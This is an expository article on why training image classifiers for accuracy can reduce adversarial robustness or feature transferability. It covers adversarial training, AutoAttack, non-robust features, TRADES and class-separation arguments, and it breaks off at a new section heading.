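# How training for accuracy can cost robustness and transferability

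## What accuracy, robustness and transfer mean, and which results seem to conflict

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers judge it mainly by its accuracy, the share of new pictures that it labels correctly. People who use these networks also care about robustness and transferability. Robustness is resistance to small, deliberately chosen changes in the picture. Transferability is how much the network's learning helps with a different task, such as telling car models apart after training on photographs of everyday objects. Since about 2018, experiments have shown that a change in training that improves one of these properties can damage another, and researchers disagree about why.

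Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. These experiments use the version of ImageNet that has photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images, 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively.

### Training a classifier

In supervised training, each example is an input x with its correct label y. The network passes x through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The numbers from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, are called the features, or representation, of the input. The final layer multiplies the features h by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b. The result, z = Wh + b, holds one score per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

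Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. The usual choice is softmax cross-entropy. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The loss is then −log p_y, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Stochastic gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the average loss over a few examples at a time.

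No finite logits give a probability of exactly one, so the loss never reaches zero. Training can therefore keep changing the features long after the network labels every training image correctly. Standard accuracy, or clean accuracy, is the share of unmodified test images, not used in training, that the network labels correctly.

### Perturbations and robust accuracy

A classifier with high standard accuracy can misclassify an image that looks, to a person, the same as one it labels correctly. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change δ that turns a correct answer on x into a wrong answer on x + δ. Researchers define "small" by choosing a norm, which measures the size of δ, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size the attacker may use. The norm and budget together define the threat model. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the whole network,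 including its weights.

Most papers measure changes to an image with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust networks with fixed budgets. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for the CIFAR datasets, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet.

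The two CIFAR budgets allow perturbations of different sizes. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker who changes each by 8/255, about 3% of the range, produces a perturbation of l2 length 1.7. That is more than three times the l2 budget, so a score under one norm is a poor guide to the score under the other. Both budgets are small enough that the true label should stay the same. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to such perturbations as necessary but not sufficient, since a network can withstand them and still fail when the image is rotated or its colours are shifted.

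Standard training ignores perturbations. Adversarial training builds them into the objective:

| Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|
| min over θ of E[ L(x, y; θ) ] | min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ] |

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss and E for the average over training examples. The two objectives differ only in the inner maximum. Standard training lowers the loss on each image as it is, while adversarial training lowers it on the version of that image within the budget that has the highest loss.

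In practice the training program only approximates this maximum, usually by projected gradient descent. It computes how the loss changes with each colour value, moves the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings it back within the budget if necessary, and repeats. Then it updates the weights on the perturbed images. The repeated steps make adversarial training considerably slower than standard training.

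Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers attack the network and measure the share of images it still labels correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss harmful perturbations. A weak attack misses more of them, which makes the estimate too high. For example, projected gradient descent can stall on a very confident network, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero when the probability of the correct class is close to one.

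Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to avoid such failures. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and use different losses
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
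- Square Attack, which needs no gradients at all

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that it is still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. Bunzel reports in *VanillaBench* (2026) that the most robust network for CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 budget labels 93.6% of unmodified test images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

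### Reusing features on a new task

Transfer learning starts from a network trained on a source task, often ImageNet classification, and reuses it for a target task with different images and labels. In fixed-feature transfer, researchers freeze all the network's weights and train only a simple classifier, usually linear, on the penultimate-layer features the network produces for the target images. In fine-tuning, they replace the final layer and continue training all the weights on the target task.

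Fixed-feature transfer tests what the features already contain. If images of two car models produce identical features, no classifier on top can separate them. Fine-tuning lets the network relearn that distinction.

For several years, researchers expected a more accurate ImageNet network to be a better starting point for other tasks, and strong evidence supported this. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 network architectures with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8% on 12 target datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average target accuracy was 0.99 with fixed features and 0.96 after fine-tuning. It was 0.55 for networks trained from scratch on the target data. Those networks use no ImageNet weights, so some of the correlation seems to come from the architectures themselves. Fine-tuning beat fixed features in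 179 of the 192 pairings of network and dataset.

Kornblith and colleagues got the fixed-feature correlation of 0.99 after retraining all 16 networks with the same settings. When they instead used versions published by other groups, each trained with its own recipe, the correlation fell to 0.37 and was no longer statistically significant.

They traced the difference to four choices in those recipes. Two were common regularisers, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Label smoothing shifts a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, and dropout switches off random features during training. The other two were an extra output branch and a missing scale parameter in the normalisation layers. Together, these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but changed fixed-feature transfer performance by about as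 much as the gap between the worst and best architectures. So the correlation holds across architectures when the training recipe stays fixed, but a recipe that raises ImageNet accuracy may not give better features.

### Within-class variation and neural collapse

Two photographs with the same label normally produce different features. Within-class variation is how large these differences are relative to the differences between classes. It is low when the features of all dogs form a tight cluster far from the cluster for cats, and high when the dog cluster is broad, with breeds and poses in different parts of it. Telling dogs from cats requires only that the clusters stay apart, but a later task about breeds depends on the spread within the dog cluster.

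Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described the extreme case. They trained three families of network on seven image datasets and kept going after the training error had effectively reached zero. Four tendencies appeared, which they named neural collapse:

1. The features of each training image approach the average for its class, so that within-class variation shrinks towards zero.
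2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, approach equal lengths and the widest equal angles that geometry allows. With C classes the cosine of each angle is −1/(C − 1), which gives 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.
3. The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average, apart from a common scale.
4. The network's decision comes to match a simple rule: choose the class whose average lies nearest.

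For the first tendency, they computed Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Σ_W is the covariance of features around their class averages, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages themselves, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. This quantity compares variation within classes to variation between them, and it fell throughout training. In the review *Neural Collapse*, Kothapalli (2022) counts a network as collapsed when measures of all four properties approach zero. Networks in ordinary use stop short of that, so it is usually more useful to ask how tightly the features of each class cluster.

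The original experiments used the same number of training images in every class, no data augmentation (random cropping or flipping of training images), and 300 to 350 passes through the data. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites later theoretical results that extend to more settings, including proofs that wide networks collapse when training penalises large weights and that collapse is the best attainable solution in deep, regularised versions of two common designs, ResNets and Transformers.

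A more serious limit is that the first property concerns training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, repeated the measurements on test images from five datasets and found no collapse in any of them, though the training images from the same datasets had formed much tighter clusters. They also explained why full collapse on new images would be undesirable. Suppose a network is trained only to tell animals from objects, on a dataset with ten equally common classes, five of each. If every new image landed on one of two points, five classes would share each point, so no classifier on those fixed features could get more than 20% right on the original ten classes.

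Papyan and colleagues credited collapse with better accuracy and robustness, but their evidence for both is modest. Test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points between the moment training error reached zero and the end of training. On ImageNet, the hardest of the seven datasets, it fell for two of the three networks, from 65.4% to 64.5% and from 65.0% to 62.4%. They tested robustness with a single attack, DeepFool, on 100 test images per pairing of dataset and network, which is a much weaker check than AutoAttack.

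### Three findings

Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, on full training sets, the decline grows with the strength of the attacker, although adversarial training can improve standard accuracy when there are few training examples. Bunzel compared robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust networks' standard accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on dataset and perturbation budget, or 4.0 to 14.0 points lower when the architectures matched exactly.

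Losses that group each class's examples more tightly can raise source accuracy but produce features that transfer less well. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that seven of eight alternatives to plain softmax cross-entropy improved ImageNet accuracy, by up to 0.9 points, but their fixed features did worse on most target tasks. After fine-tuning, the choice of loss made little difference.

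Salman, Ilyas and colleagues found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) that adversarially trained networks often transfer better than ordinary networks, although they are less accurate on ImageNet. The best adversarially trained networks matched or beat ordinary ones on 12 target datasets when the networks' features were kept fixed, and broadly did so again after fine-tuning.

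The word "trade-off" can obscure differences between these results. Adversarial training uses a new objective to improve robustness, but it typically lowers standard accuracy by several points. The alternative losses raise standard accuracy by less than one point, but their features transfer less well. When adversarially trained networks are used for transfer, their features are better even though their source accuracy is lower.

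Both transfer results differ from the 2018 study, in which accuracy and transfer rose together. They came from changing the training recipe, the one condition that study held constant. Whatever adds the last few points of source accuracy may also harm robustness or transfer, which would fit the direction of all three findings. But the findings could also have separate causes, since adversarial perturbations act on the input, within-class variation is a property of the features, and the definitions don't link the two.

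## The view that the data force a choice between accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training may lower standard accuracy because of the data themselves. Some patterns that help to predict a label may be so faint that a perturbation within the budget can reverse them. A classifier that relies on these patterns is easy to fool, and one that ignores them loses accuracy, even with unlimited training examples. A more optimistic explanation is that training sets are too small or the methods too crude, in which case more data or better methods would remove the loss.

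### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues made the case with an artificial task simple enough to work out by hand. Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and d + 1 input numbers. The first number equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d numbers follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Tsipras and colleagues call the input numbers features. In research on robust and non-robust features, the word means a pattern in the input, not an output of the penultimate layer.

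When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature alone predicts the label 95% of the time, while any one of the weak features does so 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of their noise. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

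Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to ε = 0.06. This is small compared with both the noise in each weak feature and the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. The attacker subtracts 0.06y from each weak feature. Their average then has mean −0.03y and the same standard deviation as before, so its sign is almost always wrong. The attacker can shrink the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94 in size, so it keeps its sign.

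| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

The most accurate classifier possible combines both kinds of evidence and reaches about 99.95% accuracy. It gets most of that accuracy from the weak features, so the attack defeats it too.

### Why no classifier avoids the conflict

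Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier on this task with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η. When p = 0.95, p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this limit.

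The proof relies on the fact that shifting the weak features by 2η against the label gives them exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. A classifier therefore cannot detect the change from those features.

A classifier predicts against the weak features when it chooses the label opposite to the one their distribution indicates. Let A be the probability that it does so when the strong feature agrees with the weak ones, and B the probability that it does so when the strong feature conflicts with them, each averaged over the two labels.

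- Without an attack, the weak features indicate the correct label, so predicting against them is always an error. The strong feature agrees with them with probability p. The standard error is therefore pA + (1 − p)B.
- Under attack, the weak features indicate the wrong label, so predicting against them is always correct. The strong feature now conflicts with them whenever it is right, which has probability p. Robust accuracy is therefore at most (1 − p)A + pB.

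The same behaviour counts as an error on unperturbed inputs and as a success under attack. Because p is at least one half, each term in the expression for accuracy under attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the matching term in the expression for standard error. Robust accuracy is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error, which is the theorem.

This argument concerns only the probabilities that generate the data, so the result holds for any training method, any number of training examples and any network, however large.

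For their second theorem, Tsipras and colleagues used linear classifiers, which add up the features with fixed weights, and made the weak features in this task slightly stronger, with η at least 4/√d. Standard training then gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training reaches p on both measures. It must give every weak feature a weight of zero, because the attacker can take away more from each one than it contributes on average. The classifier that best meets the adversarial objective therefore has lower standard accuracy than the one from standard training.

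### How far the conflict depends on the data and the budget

The theorem proves that some data force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Its task is oddly designed, but the same conflict appears in a much more ordinary setting. Suppose the inputs of each class are normally distributed, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier weights the inputs by Σ⁻¹μ, so it relies heavily on directions with little noise, even where the class means are close together.

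*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the best robust classifier for such data under an l2 budget. Its weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the budget. Adding τI has the same effect as adding equal noise in every direction, which makes the most difference in the directions that had the least noise.

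For example, a classifier might receive two numbers, one with class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other with class means of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The most accurate classifier gives the second number 20 times the weight of the first. It is right 98.7% of the time without an attacker, but only 1.3% of the time against an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5. The classifier that does best against this attacker gives the second number less than half the weight of the first. It is right 86.1% of the time without the attacker and 70.6% of the time against it.

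If the noise is the same in every direction, the two formulas give the same classifier and the conflict disappears. Kumano concludes that adversarial training can reduce standard accuracy even with unlimited data, depending on the shape of the data.

Whether the data force a choice between accuracy and robustness also depends on the attacker's budget, ε. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker limited to ε = 0.01 could lower the mean of the averaged weak features only from 0.03 to 0.02, and averaging would still be right 97.7% of the time. The strong feature does better under attack only when ε exceeds about 0.014.

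Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove a general result of this kind for two-class problems. They allow the classifier to take any shape and compare the decision boundary of the most accurate classifier with that of the most robust one. The two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners. The result requires, among other things, that the balance between the two classes changes steadily across the boundary.

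The earlier theorem covers classifiers of every kind, but Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers and contrast their work with it. The two results are compatible because a budget of 2η is not small for the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where it is enough to exchange the two classes' weak features. For any fixed set of well-behaved data, a small enough budget forces little trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But the constant in this result depends on the data and typically grows with the number of input dimensions, so it does not show whether 8/255 is a small budget for photographs.

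### What happens as the training set grows

If a shortage of examples caused the loss of accuracy, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on different-sized subsets of three datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST's handwritten digits, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones such as dog, bird and insect.

The benefit of adversarial training on small training sets was clearest on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the training sets grew, and then became a disadvantage. Tsipras and colleagues explain the early benefit as a form of data augmentation. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore changes that should not affect the label, which it may not learn from a small training set alone. With more examples, the network can also learn faint but real patterns, and adversarial training prevents it from using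 them.

For the full CIFAR-10 training set and l-infinity budgets, they reported:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.20% | 0.99% at 2/255, 0.00% at 8/255 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| Adversarial, ε = 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

The researchers also tested whether standard accuracy fell only because the network never trained on unmodified images. At a perturbation size of 8/255, a network trained on half original and half perturbed images reached 84.72% standard accuracy, about five points more than with perturbed images alone, but its robust accuracy fell by about four points, to 37.56%. Adding original images to the training data therefore did not remove the trade-off.

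Adversarial training reduced standard accuracy much less on MNIST. With an l-infinity budget of 0.1, accuracy was almost unchanged, at 99.36% compared with 99.31% without adversarial training. A budget of 0.3 lowered it to 97.37%.

These results fit the view that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data, since the trade-off appeared as the number of training examples grew. But CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap would close again with far more.

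### Non-robust features in real images

The artificial task shows what non-robust features could do. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for such features in photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for each input. A useful, non-robust feature has an average that is positive before the attack and negative after it.

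In the worked example above, the attack lowers the strong feature's average from 0.90 to 0.84 and each weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03. Standard training lowers its loss by using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

Ilyas and colleagues used a neural network to filter out non-robust features, since nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete those ones directly. They first adversarially trained the network on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5. For each training image x, they then picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until the robust network's penultimate-layer outputs were close to those for x. They gave the resulting image the label of x. It contains the patterns of x that the robust network uses, and anything else in it comes from the random image and is unrelated to the label.

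They called the result the robust dataset. As a control, they built a non-robust dataset the same way, but with an ordinary network as the filter. They then used standard training to train new networks on each dataset and tested them on the original test images.

| Training images | Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
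| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust dataset | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust dataset produced a fairly robust network, even though training never perturbed an image. Networks trained on the two filtered datasets had similar standard accuracy, so the poorer quality of filtered images does not explain the difference in robustness. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, which makes it unlikely that the images merely encoded the filter's weights.

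The new network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. The gap arose partly because the new network was less robust on new images than on its training images, and partly because ordinary test images differ from filtered ones. The experiment shows that the training data strongly affect robustness, but not that filtering can replace adversarial training.

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful by themselves. For each training image, they chose a target class, computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and labelled the perturbed image as that class. To a person, the dataset looks wrongly labelled, since a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified images with the correct labels.

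They chose the target class in two ways. In one dataset it was random, so the visible content of an image had almost no relation to its label. In the other it was always the class after the original one in the list. This is a harder test because the visible content predicts the new labels perfectly. A network that learned from that content would label every dog as the next class, and would get almost nothing right on the original test set.

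| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must carry patterns that also predict the correct class in ordinary photographs. With random targets, however, a perturbation can also add a little robust evidence for the target class. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found it could account for a small amount of accuracy. The fixed rule largely avoids this problem because the robust evidence there points to the wrong class.

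A control supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations with an adversarially trained network and used the fixed rule. The new network's accuracy on the correct labels fell to 5.8%, and it matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time, so it had learned from the visible content.

The finding extends beyond everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment with random target classes on five sets of medical images, and all five networks scored well above chance. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was 59.24% on tissue images (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%).

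Non-robust features do not explain all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but from which another cannot learn to classify well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Removing a blind spot need not reduce accuracy, so the data force a choice between accuracy and robustness only to the extent that vulnerability comes from useful features.

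These experiments show that non-robust features are enough for moderate accuracy, but they don't establish the stronger claim that the highest accuracy requires them. Ilyas and colleagues themselves give an artificial example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Adversarial training finds it, while standard training relies on a non-robust feature that predicts the label.

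In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, so robust evidence alone cannot classify every example correctly. For photographs, the main evidence that robust features are insufficient is that adversarially trained networks are less accurate, which is the fact the theory is meant to explain.

On ImageNet, non-robust features can also mislead. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially under an l2 budget of 1. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of the unmodified images, and only the robust one was right on another 4.3%. The robust network was therefore 5.7 points less accurate overall.

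When they filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network's accuracy on the first group fell from 100% to 23.7%. On the second group, a milder filter raised it from zero to 31.8%. Both changes are consistent with fine patterns helping on some images and misleading on others. But two networks trained in the same way would also disagree on some images, so the groups do not measure the effect of non-robust features exactly.

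### Choosing a point on the trade-off with TRADES

If robustness costs accuracy, a training method should let its user decide how much to pay. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed TRADES for this purpose. They start by dividing the robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

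Natural error is one minus standard accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that a perturbation within the budget can move across the decision boundary. In the earlier example, the classifier that averages the weak features has a natural error of 0.13% and a boundary error of 99.74%. The classifier that uses the strong feature has a natural error of 5% and no boundary error.

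Zhang and colleagues give another example, in which the input is a single number between 0 and 1 and the label alternates in stripes of width ε. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error. It is useless in practice but has the lowest possible robust error.

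A program cannot easily minimise these two shares directly, because they change in jumps as inputs cross the boundary. TRADES replaces them with a smooth loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output for input x. The first term compares the prediction on the original image with the correct label and reduces natural error. The second compares the predictions on the original and perturbed images and reduces boundary error by pushing the decision boundary away from the data. Ordinary adversarial training compares the prediction on the perturbed image with the correct label, so it does not control the two errors separately.

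The weight β sets the price. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ.) A small β favours standard accuracy, and a large β favours predictions that stay the same under perturbation, even if they are wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on two datasets, with l-infinity budgets of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST:

| β | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST standard | MNIST robust |
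|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy as β rises. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, standard accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because MNIST is an easier task. They measured robust accuracy with projected gradient descent alone, so the true values are probably somewhat lower.

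Mouton and colleagues trained networks on their medical images using TRADES with β = 5 and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Balanced accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue images and from 82.90% to 72.60% on the retinal scans. Under AutoAttack, the robust networks scored between 57% and 74%, while the ordinary ones scored almost zero.

The division into two errors holds for any classifier on any data, so it doesn't prove that lowering one error must raise the other. The curves show what one method achieved with particular networks and training sets. Their shape is consistent with a conflict in the data, but a method that used its data poorly could produce similar curves.

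### The objection that people are both accurate and robust

People recognise objects accurately, and tiny changes to pixels rarely confuse them. If human vision is both accurate and robust, photographs must contain enough robust evidence to identify what they show, and the artificial task is a poor model of real photographs.

Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues cite figures consistent with this reply in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019). With five guesses allowed per ImageNet image, people had an error rate of 5.1% and a ResNet had an error rate of 3.57%. However, some of the human errors may reflect unfamiliarity with the 1,000 specialised labels rather than a lack of robust evidence in the images.

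Itazuri and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine texture and more on large shapes, which brings them closer to human vision. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 71.52% on ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 75.84% for the standard one. It did better than the standard network on versions with altered textures but intact outlines, at 11.08% against 6.90%, although both scores are low.

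*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats non-robust features as real predictive patterns that people fail to recognise, perhaps because human eyesight is not sharp enough or because the patterns are spread across the whole image. If so, people are robust partly because they miss information that a network can use, and this makes them less accurate wherever that information matters.

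Tsipras and colleagues also reply that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for a benchmark, today's networks may still depend on non-robust features for their accuracy, so adversarial training would make them less accurate. This explains the observed loss, but the data would then not force a choice between accuracy and robustness. The cause would be whatever prevents current training from finding the better classifier.

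## The view that limited data and training methods cause the loss of accuracy

Some researchers think that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on photographs, and that more data, better training or larger networks would produce one. They have to show that such a classifier exists and explain why current training methods don't produce one.

### The distance between classes

No classifier can resist an attack that can turn images of two different classes into the same picture. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether images in common datasets are close enough for this to happen. They call data r-separated if any two examples with different labels are at least 2r apart. An attacker who can move each example by less than r can then never bring two such examples to the same point.

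They measured l-infinity distances between images in MNIST, CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. For every training image and every test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Separation needed (2ε) | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
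|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues left out a few images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels. All the remaining distances between classes exceed 2ε, twice the perturbation budget, by a factor of 1.5 on SVHN and 18 on Restricted ImageNet. The Restricted ImageNet budget is about a third of the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, but the classes are far enough apart for the larger budget too.

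### A robust classifier built from distances

For separated data, Yang and colleagues construct a classifier that makes no errors, with or without an attacker. Let dist(x, X_i) be the distance from an input x to the nearest member of class i. The classifier gives each class the score

f_i(x) = dist(x, X_i) / r

and picks the class with the lowest score. The proof has three steps:

1. An unmodified example of class y has distance zero from its own class, so f_y = 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so its score is at least 2.
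2. Moving an input by some distance s changes its distance from any class by at most s, so each score changes by at most s/r.
3. After a perturbation smaller than r, f_y is still below 1 and every other score is still above 1. The prediction stays the same.

On CIFAR-10, r could be 0.106. After a perturbation of 0.031, an image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other class.

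The second step is that the scores are locally Lipschitz, meaning that near each example they change by at most a constant times the change in the input. Standard training produces far less smooth networks. Yang and colleagues searched around each CIFAR-10 test image for the largest change in the network's output per unit change in the input. The average was 426 after standard training, 26 after adversarial training and 13 after TRADES with β = 6.

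Yang and colleagues also trained networks on both the training and test images. On CIFAR-10, the network labelled 100.00% of the test images correctly, and 99.99% under attack. Standard architectures can therefore represent an accurate and robust classifier for these images. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off and that it is not inherent.

### Why separation does not settle the matter

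The distance-based classifier requires every possible member of each class, but a real training set contains only some of them, and a new image is at some distance from all of those. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to whole distributions, while they measured only samples. They argue that close pairs of images from different classes must at least be rare, since they found none in the test sets.

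This argument is weak when the inputs have many dimensions. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features and ε = 0.06, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new examples. Yet in a sample of 50,000 examples from that task, any two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, because a large difference could occur in any of the 10,000. That is more than 30 times the separation needed, so the sample would easily pass the test that Yang and colleagues applied to photographs.

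In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels. The smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still twice the distance the theorem requires. So a perfectly robust classifier exists for the randomly labelled training images too, although it would be useless for predicting the labels of new images.

Their training results suggest that the difficulty is in generalising to new images. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network labelled 99.84% of unmodified training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.51% on test images. On unmodified images, its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points from training to test, while the ordinary network's fell by only 6.

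Dropout, a standard technique for improving generalisation, recovered part of the lost accuracy. On SVHN, it raised the standard accuracy of a method that trains on both original and perturbed images from 92.39% to 95.19%, close to the 96.66% of an ordinary network with dropout. Robust accuracy also rose, from 51.39% to 55.22%. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, where it raised the standard accuracy of adversarial training to 85.20%, still more than eight percentage points below ordinary training.

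*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the problem is learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and that the amount of training data matters greatly. It bases this mainly on networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs.

### How correctly labelled data can raise the error

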